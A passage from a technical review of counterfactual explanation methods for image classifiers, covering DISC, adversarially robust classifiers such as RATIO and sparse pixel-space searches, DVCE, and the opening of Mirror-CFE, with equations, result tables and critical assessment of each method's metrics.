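Each $b_j$ is a randomly chosen frequency, and each $a_j$ sets the strength of a wave. For example, a wave that completes ten cycles across the width of the image has a sine of 0 at horizontal position 0.50 and 0.59 at position 0.51, about one pixel away. The network's inputs at these positions then differ by 0.59 instead of 0.01, which makes it much easier for the network to draw a sharp edge there. DISC uses 256 random waves, whose frequencies in each direction have a standard deviation of ten cycles.

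The waves then pass through fully connected layers. Most networks set negative values to zero after each layer, but DISC's INR applies a sine instead, so a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns its input $h$ into $\sin(Wh+b)$. Thiagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such layers are better at reproducing natural images and their derivatives, the rates at which colours change across the image.

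In the paper's *Supplementary*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues specify a network with five layers of 512 units and an output layer of three. It has about 1.3 million weights for an image of 27,648 numbers, so it can probably reproduce almost any picture, including adversarial examples. Like the deep image prior, it contains no information about faces or lesions.

### Predicted loss and class centroids

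That information has to come from the term $M$, for which DISC has two versions. The first uses the loss estimator $G$ from the skin-lesion study:

$$M(x)=|G(x)-s^*|$$

The target $s^*$ is the median predicted loss over held-out validation images. The term therefore penalises images that look either too easy or too hard to classify. This should reduce the risk of caricatures, which a very low target would encourage.

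In one example, the query image had missing pixels. Without the term, the search reproduced the gap and still obtained the target label. Adding the term produced a counterfactual with the gap filled in, although the search had no information about where the gap was. This result looks better but is harder to interpret, because the user sees the repair and the class change in the same picture and has to guess which pixels belong to which.

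The second version of $M$ uses prototypes. It relies on a design called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), in which a network learns one centroid per class, a typical point among its features. During training, a moving average of the features of each class updates its centroid. Let $K_s(x)$ and $K_t(x)$ be the similarity of an image's features to the centroids of the source and target class, on a scale that is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away from it. The term is

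$$M(x)=\max\bigl(K_s(x)-K_t(x)+0.5,\;0\bigr)$$

An image with a similarity of 0.3 to the "not smiling" centroid and 0.6 to the "smiling" centroid gets a penalty of 0.2. The penalty disappears once the similarity to the target centroid is 0.5 higher than the similarity to the other, which requires a target similarity of at least 0.5.

The centroid term hardly improved on a search with no $M$, even though its centroids lie in the network's own feature space. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototypes come from a separate encoder, so one might expect the centroids to be more faithful and at least as helpful. In the example faces, the predicted-loss term changed the mouth and cheeks, while the centroid term left them largely unchanged. Thiagarajan and colleagues conclude that similarity to a centroid can be used to detect images completely unlike the training data but not mild departures from it.

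A simpler reason may be that the centroid term nearly duplicates the cross-entropy term, since a DUQ network labels an image by its most similar centroid. An adversarial pattern that moves the features to the target centroid satisfies both. Van Looveren and Klaise measure distance with an encoder that is not used for classification, so a pattern tailored to the classifier need not change the encoder's codes at all. If this is right, their prototypes improve realism partly because they lie outside the classifier, which is also the reason to doubt their faithfulness. However, the results table has no column for the centroid term, so the judgement that it fails rests on example images.

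### Freeing the layers one at a time

Even with a realism term, the search can settle on irrelevant changes. Lowering $\lambda_1$ allows larger changes, but if all the weights of the drawing network are free from the start, it often leads to unrealistic images. DISC therefore works in rounds:

1. Free the first few layers of the drawing network and keep the others at their initial values.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on the full objective.
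3. Free one more layer, multiply $\lambda_1$ by a factor $\kappa$ below 1, and begin the next round.

With a $\kappa$ of 0.8, for example, a $\lambda_1$ of 1 falls to 0.41 by the fifth round. The early rounds can alter the image in few ways and are strongly pulled towards the query, so the later rounds, which permit larger changes, start from an image that is already close to it. With a deep image prior, each round unfreezes one more downsampling block and one more upsampling block of the U-Net.

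Thiagarajan and colleagues say that the schedule gives much better images, but their table does not isolate its effect. The schedule also introduces choices unrelated to the classifier. Kelly and colleagues warn that a counterfactual may reflect the optimisation procedure as well as the classifier's decision boundary. How far DISC raises a hairline, for example, presumably depends on $\kappa$ and the number of rounds.

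### Three measurements

The experiments use CelebA, with 202,599 portraits, and the ISIC 2018 collection of skin lesions. Thiagarajan and colleagues reduced all images to 96 by 96 pixels and trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 90% of each collection. For the main results, they made "smiling" counterfactuals of 5,000 unsmiling faces and "mole" counterfactuals of 800 melanomas. Most of these melanomas probably came from the classifier's own training images, because the remaining 10% contains only about 1,000 lesions across all seven classes.

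The DISC paper reports three scores, including the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the query and those of the counterfactual. Most work on counterfactuals favors a small difference, called proximity. Because a change must be visible to explain anything, the DISC paper instead favors a large difference, as long as the changes stay in one place.

Concentration measures whether the changes stay in one place. It is the area of the smallest box containing every pixel that changed by at least 0.05, as a share of the image, so lower is better. If that box is 30 by 20 pixels around the mouth, the score is 600/9,216, or about 0.07. One stray pixel in the top left corner would stretch the box to more than half the image. A faint adversarial pattern over the whole face would get the best possible score, zero, if every pixel changed by less than 0.05.

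The third score, classifier discrepancy, tests whether the changes carry information about the target class. Thiagarajan and colleagues train one classifier on real unsmiling and real smiling faces. They train a second classifier on the same unsmiling faces, but replace the real smiling faces with counterfactuals, and test both on real photographs. The discrepancy is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's. Each counterfactual shares its hair, pose and background with an unsmiling face, so the second classifier can learn only from what the search changed. The score resembles Kenny and Keane's substitutability, except that one of the two classes consists of real images.

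| Image prior and realism term | Faces: error | Faces: concentration | Faces: discrepancy | Lesions: error | Lesions: concentration | Lesions: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Deep image prior | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| INR | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Deep image prior, predicted loss | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
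| INR, predicted loss | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The discrepancies are the most informative figures. If the classifier trained on real faces were 90% accurate, training on the total-variation counterfactuals would give 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Training on those from the INR alone would give 64%, and adding the predicted loss would raise this to 82%. The predicted loss makes a larger difference than the choice of drawing network. Without it, the INR does worse than the deep image prior on faces and better on lesions, but both gaps are small compared with the reported spread. The INR has the lower discrepancy on both datasets when the predicted loss is added.

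But a low discrepancy does not establish faithfulness to the classifier, because an image editor that added convincing smiles to all 5,000 faces without using the classifier would also score close to zero.

The pixel errors are harder to interpret. Total variation has the largest error on both datasets, which Thiagarajan and colleagues consider a weakness because the changes are spread over the whole image. A large error is therefore good only when the box is small, and even then it is weak evidence that the explanation is good. A black rectangle over the mouth would have a small box and could have a large error without explaining anything about smiling. The discrepancy would reveal the problem, because a classifier that had learned to look for black rectangles would fail on real photographs.

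The scale of the errors is also unclear. In the best version, the box covers 18% of a face on average. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, the mean squared error could be at most about 0.18, even if every pixel in the box turned from black to white and every pixel outside it changed by the full 0.05. The table gives 0.22. The pixel values may have been on a wider scale, or the figures may be square roots, since the text calls the measure an $\ell_2$ error. Either way, one can compare the errors with each other but not with those of other methods.

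The table also doesn't report validity for any of the five versions, so readers can't tell how many of the 5,000 faces the classifier labelled "smiling" after the search.

### What the images show

In the example faces, the best version of DISC changes the mouth and cheeks to produce a smile. Thiagarajan and colleagues also tried two other attributes, with a separate classifier for each. DISC changes the hairline to turn "not bald" into "bald", and mainly the area around the eyes to turn "young" into "old". A person would look in the same places, which is reassuring about realism, but a test on a classifier with a known fault, such as reliance on the copyright tag that Bender and colleagues planted, would be more informative.

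The lesion examples show that a compact change is not always the right one. DISC changed a concentrated area on the lesion when converting between vascular lesions and benign keratoses, which differ in colour and intensity. It made broader changes to the border and symmetry when turning a dermatofibroma into a basal cell carcinoma. If those features separate the two diagnoses, the broad change is the better explanation, even though it gets a worse concentration score. As in the 2020 study, the method's inventors themselves judged that the changes match the signs doctors look for. They ran no user study with doctors or lay people, so there is no evidence that DISC's images help anyone understand a classifier better.

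Thiagarajan and colleagues also tested DISC on corrupted portraits, using the smile classifier trained on clean ones. In their examples, DISC still changed the mouth and cheeks, which they attribute to the predicted loss and the schedule. They describe DISC as robust on this basis, but they report no scores for this test, and a few successful pictures cannot show how often the method fails. They also note that the search tends to clean up the noise. As with the missing pixels, the difference between query and counterfactual then includes repairs unrelated to the smile.

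In the supplement, Thiagarajan and colleagues compare DISC's counterfactuals with ones made by a generative adversarial network. As they had expected, the network's images were better, with a lower Fréchet inception distance and higher precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover. All three metrics measure realism, so they show how much of it the user gives up by doing without a generator, but they don't show which method reveals more about the classifier.

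### What the user needs

DISC is intended to explain a classifier when its training data are unavailable, but its best version needs labelled data. The classifier's makers must train the loss predictor together with the classifier, as in the skin-lesion study. Computing the median used as the target requires another set of images. Similarly, the centroid version requires the network to learn its centroids during training.

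Someone who has only an ordinary trained classifier can use only the versions of DISC without $M$. Their discrepancies on faces are 0.23 and 0.26, about three times that of the full method, and in the examples they change the label without producing a visible smile. The claim that DISC needs only the trained classifier is therefore true only of these versions, which work poorly.

Every query also requires its own search, so the main test on 5,000 faces meant fitting 5,000 new INRs for each version of the method. The GdVAE needs no search. Larger images would require more computation: at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each gradient step would evaluate the INR at about 114 times as many positions as at 96 by 96. Quality might suffer too. *End-to-End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification* (2025), which fits sine networks to single images for a different purpose, notes that there may be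 room for better reconstructions, especially at high resolution.

### Later tests

Little later work has tested DISC. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, mention it in half a sentence and leave it out of their comparison on CelebA, although they also explain a smile classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, list it among earlier methods as an example of a deep image prior. Their method addresses much the same situation, in which the user cannot get the training data, but relies on a large diffusion model pretrained on other images. Such models have weakened the practical case for DISC wherever they cover the subject. The argument about faithfulness remains, because a pretrained generator brings in far more outside information than an untrained network.

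The one substantial test of DISC is in *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, November 2026), which explains deepfake detectors, classifiers that tell genuine pictures of faces from manipulated ones. No code for DISC was available, so the team rebuilt it from the published description. They chose the INR and trained the loss predictor on labelled images after the detectors had been trained. This avoids joint training but still requires labelled data.

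They took 400 manipulated images from each of two collections, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, and looked for changes that would make the detector classify them as real. They compared DISC with ACE (the method behind the high cheekbones and red cheeks mentioned at the start), with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on deepfakes, and with their own method. Their method steers FLUX, another pre-trained generator, and concentrates the changes in the regions that, according to a heat map, most influenced the detector.

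The main score, COUT, measures how much of the change to the query is necessary. It ranks the pixels by how much they changed and copies them from the counterfactual into the query in ten steps, recording the detector's output each time. COUT is the average score of the target class minus the average score of the source class. It is 0.9 if the first tenth of the pixels switches the detector's output completely from the source class to the target class, and −0.9 if the switch happens only at the last step.

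The table shows the results for a detector based on EfficientNet, a convolutional network. LPIPS is again the perceptual distance from the query.

| Method | FaceForensics++: flip rate | FaceForensics++: COUT | FaceForensics++: LPIPS | Celeb-DF: flip rate | Celeb-DF: COUT | Celeb-DF: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | 100% | 0.189 | 0.018 | 100% | 0.457 | 0.012 |
| ACE | 55.0% | −0.095 | 0.033 | 50.0% | −0.105 | 0.016 |
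| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 98.3% | 0.437 | 0.053 | 94.8% | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| Counter-DECEIVR | 99.8% | 0.815 | 0.036 | 100% | 0.607 | 0.029 |

DISC changed the label every time, a result missing from the original paper. On Celeb-DF it also had a higher COUT than the fine-tuned generator. But its images differed least from the queries in both collections, whereas the original paper recommends DISC for changes that people can see. The low COUT on FaceForensics++ indicates that the detector's label changed only after a large part of the change had been applied. One would expect an adversarial example to show this pattern of faint changes that alter the label only when many are combined.

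They could also be a faithful explanation in this case, because deepfake detectors often rely on traces that people cannot see and that have no particular location. Removing such traces would produce faint, scattered changes. COUT cannot distinguish the two possibilities. It also gives higher scores to compact changes, which suits a method that confines its edits with a heat map, although Ntrougkas and colleagues point out that the score ranks the pixels in the same way for every method. They were also rebuilding a rival method whose published algorithm gives no values for the number of rounds, the number of steps or $\kappa$. They did vary $\kappa$ and report the setting with the best COUT among those that kept the images reasonably close to the queries.

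The rebuilt DISC did not work with Ntrougkas and colleagues' other detector, a transformer called Swin-v2. The search could not reliably reproduce the query, so they left DISC out of the results for that detector. They attribute the failure to the transformer's feature values, which are much smaller than those of a convolutional network. If all features shrink by a factor of ten, so do the distances in the first term of the objective, while the cross-entropy stays on the same scale. The first term then becomes too weak to keep the search close to the query. Rescaling the features separately for each layer might solve the problem, but they did not try it because it would have been a further departure from the published method. Thiagarajan and colleagues present DISC as suitable for any deep classifier, but they tested it only on ResNet-18s.

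## Inverting adversarially robust classifiers directly in pixel space

DISC needs a drawing network, a realism term and a schedule because an ordinary classifier will label a meaningless pattern as a smile. Another approach is to train the classifier to resist such patterns. Adjusting the pixels to raise the target class's probability then often produces recognisable features of that class, without any image prior.

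### Training on the worst nearby image

The most common way to make a classifier resist adversarial examples is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the most damaging image close to it:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}L(y,f(z))\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a training image with label $y$, and $L$ is the classification loss. The inner maximisation searches for the image $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ on which the network $f$ has the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights so that it classifies even this image correctly. The label stays the same, so $\epsilon$ must be too small for a change within that distance to alter the image's true class.

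Training solves the inner problem approximately by projected gradient descent. Each step moves the image in the direction that increases the loss. If the image ends up further than $\epsilon$ from the original, the projection shrinks the change to length $\epsilon$. With a typical seven steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

Suppose two features separate smiling from unsmiling portraits. The shape of the mouth classifies 90% of portraits correctly, and reversing it takes a change of length 2. A faint texture classifies 99% correctly, but a change of length 0.1 reverses it. Ordinary training favours the texture. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the inner search can reverse the texture in every training image but not the mouth, so the network has to rely on the mouth. A counterfactual search then has to change the mouth too, which people can see. Relying on the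 mouth also lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered portraits from 99% to 90%.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* credits Tsipras and colleagues with discovering in 2019 that robust networks learn features closer to the ones humans perceive. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate and edit images. They trained one robust classifier per dataset and changed the images by taking gradient steps that raised its class scores. DeepDream needs an image prior to do this, and DeepInversion needs the stored statistics as well.

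### RATIO: robustness on unrelated images too

Adversarial training leaves one problem unsolved. The network can still be very confident about images that belong to none of its classes, so a search may reach high confidence before any feature of the target class appears. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, address this with RATIO, which adds a second term to the training objective:

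$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i}L(y,f(z))\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o}L(u,f(z))\Bigr]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on images of the classes (the in-distribution). The second uses unrelated images (the out-distribution), for which the target is $u$, an equal probability for every class. With ten classes, the network should give each a probability of 10%, even when an attack alters the image to raise the network's confidence.

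The counterfactual for a query $x_0$ and target class $t$ is the image within a fixed distance to which the network gives the highest target probability:

$$x'=\arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^d,\;\lVert z-x_0\rVert_2\le\epsilon}p_t(z)$$

Wachter and colleagues add the distance from the original input to the objective as a penalty. Here the distance has a fixed limit instead, and the search can move as far as the limit allows even if a smaller change would flip the label. The result is therefore not necessarily the nearest counterfactual. It may also be invalid, because the limit may be too small for the search to reach the target class.

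The search also uses projected gradient steps, but it takes 500 of them and raises the target probability instead of the loss. It uses Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size. If a step produces a change of length 4 and the budget is 3, the projection multiplies the change by 0.75. A budget of 3 can shift all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image by about 0.054 (14 of the 255 brightness steps), or 100 values by 0.3 each.

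Augustin, Meinke and Hein tested RATIO on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and frogs. The unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million tiny photographs or, for Restricted ImageNet, from the remaining ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under attacks up to a distance of 0.5 (3.5 for Restricted ImageNet). Both robust networks were trained against attacks half that size.

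| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | The same, under attack | RATIO | The same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| SVHN | 97.3% | 96.7% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.8% | 37.3% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 95.5% | 36.7% | 95.5% | 43.0% |

Under the same attacks, the ordinary networks classified less than 1% of images correctly. RATIO also reduced misplaced confidence on images unrelated to CIFAR-10, where the average probability of the top class was 33.9%, compared with 55.2% after adversarial training and 62.0% after ordinary training.

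For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the search quickly reached high confidence by adding noise. For the robust networks, it added pointed ears to make a cat, wheels to make a car and antlers to make a deer. RATIO's images were about as good as those from a network adversarially trained at twice the radius. On SVHN, RATIO often drew clean digits where adversarial training at the same radius gave distorted patterns. The two networks were about equally robust, so training on unrelated images seems to improve the counterfactuals independently of robustness. Augustin, Meinke and Hein support these judgements with pictures, including a random selection, but do not score the counterfactuals.

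Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, later compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers quantitatively. RATIO's counterfactuals had the best Fréchet inception distance (FID), 19.1 against 26.7 for the runner-up. The classifier with the highest accuracy under attack had a worse FID, 34.9. Another, trained with random noise for robustness, resisted attacks fairly well, but its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class. Robustness seems necessary for good images but does not guarantee them.

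RATIO's counterfactuals also fail in some cases. For some cars, confidence in "truck" rose from 0 to 1 with little visible change to the image. In CIFAR-100, changes between "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man" were often meaningless distortions, perhaps because the unrelated training images included many people and so trained the network to be unsure about them. On Restricted ImageNet, the new features, sometimes several dog heads, often looked like a transparent layer over the original image. Augustin, Meinke and Hein attributed this to the distance measure, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

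### How the distance measure distributes the change

Boreiko and colleagues replaced that measure. They considered the family of distances

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Bigl(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image. With $p=2$ this is ordinary distance, and with $p=1$ it is the sum of absolute changes. They chose $p=1.5$.

The reason becomes clear from a single step. Let $w_i$ be the gradient of the target's log-probability at pixel value $i$. The change that gains most within the budget is

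$$\delta_i=\min\Bigl\{\gamma_i,\Bigl(\frac{|w_i|}{p\mu}\Bigr)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}\Bigr\}\,\text{sign}(w_i)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the room left before the value reaches black or white, and $\mu$ is a constant that makes the total fit the budget. For $p=2$ the exponent is 1, so a value with a tenth of the gradient changes a tenth as much. For $p=1.5$ the exponent is 2, and it changes only a hundredth as much. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the values with the largest gradients.

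Suppose a bird covers 1,000 pixels with a gradient of 1, and the background has 49,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.1. If no pixel reaches black or white, 83% of the total change falls on the background with $p=2$, because the many small changes there add up to 4,900, compared with 1,000 on the bird. With $p=1.5$, the background's share is 33%. With $p=1$, none of the change falls on the background, but if a few of the bird's pixels have slightly larger gradients than the rest, all of it falls on them and they become dots of extreme colour. Boreiko and colleagues saw such dots on a dung beetle.

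For $p=1.5$ there is no efficient way to do the projection, so they developed Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which doesn't need one. At each step, the formula above gives the image $s$ that would be best within the budget if the gradient were the same everywhere. The search then moves part of the way towards it:

$$x_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,x_k+\gamma_k\,s$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the step size, a fraction between 0 and 1. Both $x_k$ and $s$ lie within the budget, so every weighted average of them does too. The steps get shorter as the search goes on, and shrink further when progress stalls. Boreiko and colleagues ran 75 steps from each of five random starting points. At 75 steps, their method matched or beat every hand-tuned schedule they tried.

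### Results on ImageNet

The main network was a ResNet-50 that others had adversarially trained with $p=2$. The study fine-tuned it for three epochs to resist attacks under several distances at once, then made 10,000 counterfactuals from ImageNet photographs. It made more from out-of-distribution images, because a method that hardly changes an ordinary photograph automatically gets a good FID. It also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge the counterfactuals of 94 images.

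| Distance | Average FID before fine-tuning | Average FID after fine-tuning | Judged realistic | Judged to show features of the target class | Judged subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 27.6 | 22.6 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| $p=1.5$ | 16.4 | 14.8 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| $p=2$ | 15.6 | 15.5 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The case against $p=1$ is clear, but $p=1.5$ has only a small advantage over $p=2$, and $p=2$ had the better FID before fine-tuning. Boreiko and colleagues report that the differences in realism and subtlety between 1.5 and 2 are statistically significant, but their test appears to treat every answer as independent, although each participant judged many images. Even with the best distance, participants found fewer than four in ten images realistic.

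The sparser budget did not remove all the transparent overlays. In one example, the search painted a crutch on top of a flagpole. It also failed to turn a football into a tennis ball, because making black and white pixels yellow uses too much of the budget. The confidence stayed below 80% in that case, whereas successful counterfactuals usually reach 97% or more, so a user would have had a warning. Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting users vary the budget and watch the image change.

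### Watermarks, cages and hands

The counterfactuals were most useful for finding faults in the classifier. When the target was "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, the search repeatedly produced text-like patterns. Boreiko and colleagues looked through the 1,300 training photographs of that class and found watermarks on 90 of them, 53 from the same picture agency. Adding this agency's watermark to a photograph of a bell pepper made the network label it a Granny Smith.

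Starting from an image of a coral reef, the counterfactual search produced a shark when the target class was tiger shark, but a grid of bars when it was white shark, because many training photographs of white sharks show the cage that protects the diver. For the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for photographs, the search produced fingers and sometimes faces. A heat map could have revealed the classifier's association between white sharks and cages only in a photograph that contained a cage, whereas the counterfactual search added the bars to an image without one.

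### Which network the picture explains

All these images explain a robust network, and most networks in use are not robust. The robust ResNet-50 of Boreiko and colleagues labels 57.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary version and 86.6% for a larger ordinary network they also tested. The two kinds of network may also rely on different features, and adversarial training removes the ones a user might most need to know about. In the portrait example, the ordinary network uses the texture, but the robust network's counterfactual shows a mouth, which explains the robust network faithfully and the ordinary one falsely.

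One response is to deploy the robust network itself, so that the explanation and the decision come from the same model. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the dataset. RATIO lost 0.5 percentage points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100, and the gap on ImageNet is 18.5 points. Newer training methods may reduce this loss. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports strong robustness with near-original accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and parts of ImageNet, but not on the full ImageNet dataset, where the loss was largest. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models specifically to give plausible counterfactuals.

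A little robustness may also be enough. Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of different sizes. A radius of 0.1 was too small, but 0.25 gave images about as good as 0.75 and a higher accuracy (90.8% compared with 84.8%). Brief fine-tuning can also help. One epoch improved the average FID of another robust ImageNet network from 23.8 to 15.1, although its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 57.6%. This network was already robust, so the experiment does not show that brief fine-tuning can make an ordinary network explainable. Even if it could, the fine-tuned network might use different features from the original.

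A better reply is to use the robust network to generate hypotheses and then test them on the network in use. Boreiko and colleagues tested the watermark hypothesis this way by adding the watermark to the test photographs. The table gives precision, the share of images classified as "Granny Smith" that really show one.

| Network | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
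| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Larger ordinary network | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The fault also appeared in both ordinary networks. But judging from the percentages, the test set probably had only 30 Granny Smiths. If so, the ordinary ResNet-50's false "Granny Smith" labels rose from 3 to 22, out of perhaps 30,000 watermarked photographs. The watermark pushes this network towards the wrong class, but rarely far enough to change the label. Boreiko and colleagues report no such test for the cages or the hands. This kind of test also cannot find features that only the ordinary network uses, because the features it checks come from the robust network.

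The last reply is to take only the gradient from the robust network. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) does this in DVCE, a method that generates images with a diffusion model. At each step, DVCE computes the gradients of both networks. If the robust gradient points more than 30° away from the ordinary one, DVCE rotates it until the angle is 30°. A small step in that direction still raises the ordinary network's target probability, at 87% of the fastest possible rate. But if the two gradients start out perpendicular, the new direction combines 0.87 parts of the ordinary gradient with 0.5 parts of the robust one. The ordinary part could then be invisible noise that changes the label, while the robust part produces all the changes a person can see.

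Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found evidence of this by applying DVCE to a network with random weights, which has nothing to explain. Other classifiers still assigned between 14% and 23% of the resulting images to the target class, compared with at most about 4% without the borrowed gradient. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any image that the explained network does not assign to the target class, which would have removed all of the random network's images. This filter would not remove images that a trained network assigns to the target class but whose visible changes came from the robust network.

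*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses a robust network only to measure distance. The method searches for a path of generated images from the query to the target class along which the robust network's features change as little as possible. The ordinary classifier is used to check whether the last image has the target label. Tiny adversarial patterns should be less of a problem with this distance, but the robust network still influences which of the valid images the user sees. The method also needs a pre-trained generator.

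### Comparisons with newer methods

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues also compared DVCE with the sparse pixel-space search on the same robust network, without using gradients from a second network. The pixel-space search reached about the same confidence with much smaller changes to the images: the absolute shifts summed to 5,139, against 12,799 for DVCE. DVCE's images were more realistic, with an FID of 17.6 against 25.6. In a study with 20 participants, 62.0% of DVCE's images showed meaningful features of the target class, compared with 48.4% for the pixel-space search. The pixel-space search did better only on subtlety.

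Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly leave out pixel-space searches, so the current rank of these searches is unknown. Bender and colleagues tested four methods, none of them a pixel-space search. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses ACE and DVCE as baselines on ImageNet, and Oueslati and colleagues compare their method with L-DVCE, a variant of DVCE. These studies mainly explain ordinary classifiers, for which a plain pixel-space search would return adversarial examples.

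## Mirror-CFE: a decoder trained on the classifier's own features

DISC and the pixel-space searches run a new optimisation for every query. Townim Chowdhury and colleagues instead train a decoder once to turn a classifier's features back into images. Their method, Mirror-CFE (CFE is short for counterfactual explanation), presented in *Looking in the mirror* (2025), makes each counterfactual by changing the query's features and decoding the result. The classifier stays unchanged and also serves as the encoder.

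### The boundary as a mirror

The last layer of most image classifiers is linear. Let $z$ be the features it receives, $w$ the source class's weights minus the target class's, and $b$ the same difference for the constant terms. The source class then leads the target class by $w\cdot z+b$, and the points where this lead is zero form a plane. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight towards the plane and out the other side:

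$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w\cdot z+b}{|w|}\,\frac{w}{|w|}$$

The first fraction is the distance to the plane, and the second is a unit vector. At $k=0.5$ the features lie on the plane, and at $k=1$ they reach their mirror image on the other side.

If $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and a query has features $(3,4)$, the lead is $9+16-5=20$. Since $w$ has length 5, the query is 4 units from the plane. Moving 4 units in the direction $(-0.6,-0.8)$ leads to $(0.6,\,0.8)$, where the lead is zero, and moving 8 units leads to $(-1.8,\,-2.4)$, where it is −20. The formulas in the paper and its supplement both omit the first division by $|w|$. With $k=0.5$, they would give $(-9,-12)$, far behind the plane. Unless $w$ has length 1, the properties that Chowdhury and colleagues describe hold only with the division, so the omission is probably a misprint.

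At step $k$, the lead is $1-2k$ times its original value. In the example, it is 4 at $k=0.4$ and −4 at $k=0.6$. Ignoring all other classes, the source class's probability therefore falls from 98% to 2% in the middle fifth of the path. At the mirror image, the target class has the probability that the source class had at the start. Chowdhury and colleagues count every point from just past the plane to the mirror image as a counterfactual, and decode the whole path into an animation.

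The GdVAE takes the same shortest step, and *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) also moves a code across a linear boundary. Both require a model built for the purpose.

With more than two classes, moving along $w$ can lead to a third class instead of the intended one. Suppose a handwritten 4 has scores of 6 for "4", 3 for "9" and 2 for "7". Moving along $w$ swaps the first two scores only if their sum stays the same, and it may raise the score for "7" enough to make that the new label. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore search numerically for features that give scores of 3, 6 and 2, and use the straight line to that point as the path. With ten classes and hundreds of features, this means solving ten linear equations that have many solutions, so a formula should also find suitable features. On handwritten digits and clothing, the results were similar to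 the two-class version's, although the FID for digits rose from 3.20 to 6.94.

### Inverting once

Researchers had long trained small networks to invert other networks, but according to Dosovitskiy and Brox, only newer architectures made this possible for a large modern convolutional network. Their 2015 decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. But a decoder trained only to minimise pixel error returns the average of all the images that could have produced the given features. If the features do not determine exactly where a cat's whiskers are, the decoder blurs them across all the likely positions.

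Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, explain why pixel error encourages blur. If the target is a pattern of black and white stripes, a plain grey image has half the error of the same pattern shifted by one stripe. Comparing features avoids the blur but, as with Mahendran and Vedaldi's pre-images, allows unnatural images. They therefore combined both comparisons with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones while the decoder is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

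A trained decoder can produce better images than a separate search for each image, and produce them faster. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) compared the two using features from an adversarially robust AlexNet, and the decoder did better on every measure. However, a decoder needs training images, and each new classifier needs its own decoder.

### The five losses

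Mirror-CFE uses five losses to train a decoder $G$ on points along the mirror path and on the features that the classifier's feature extractor $F$ computes from real images.

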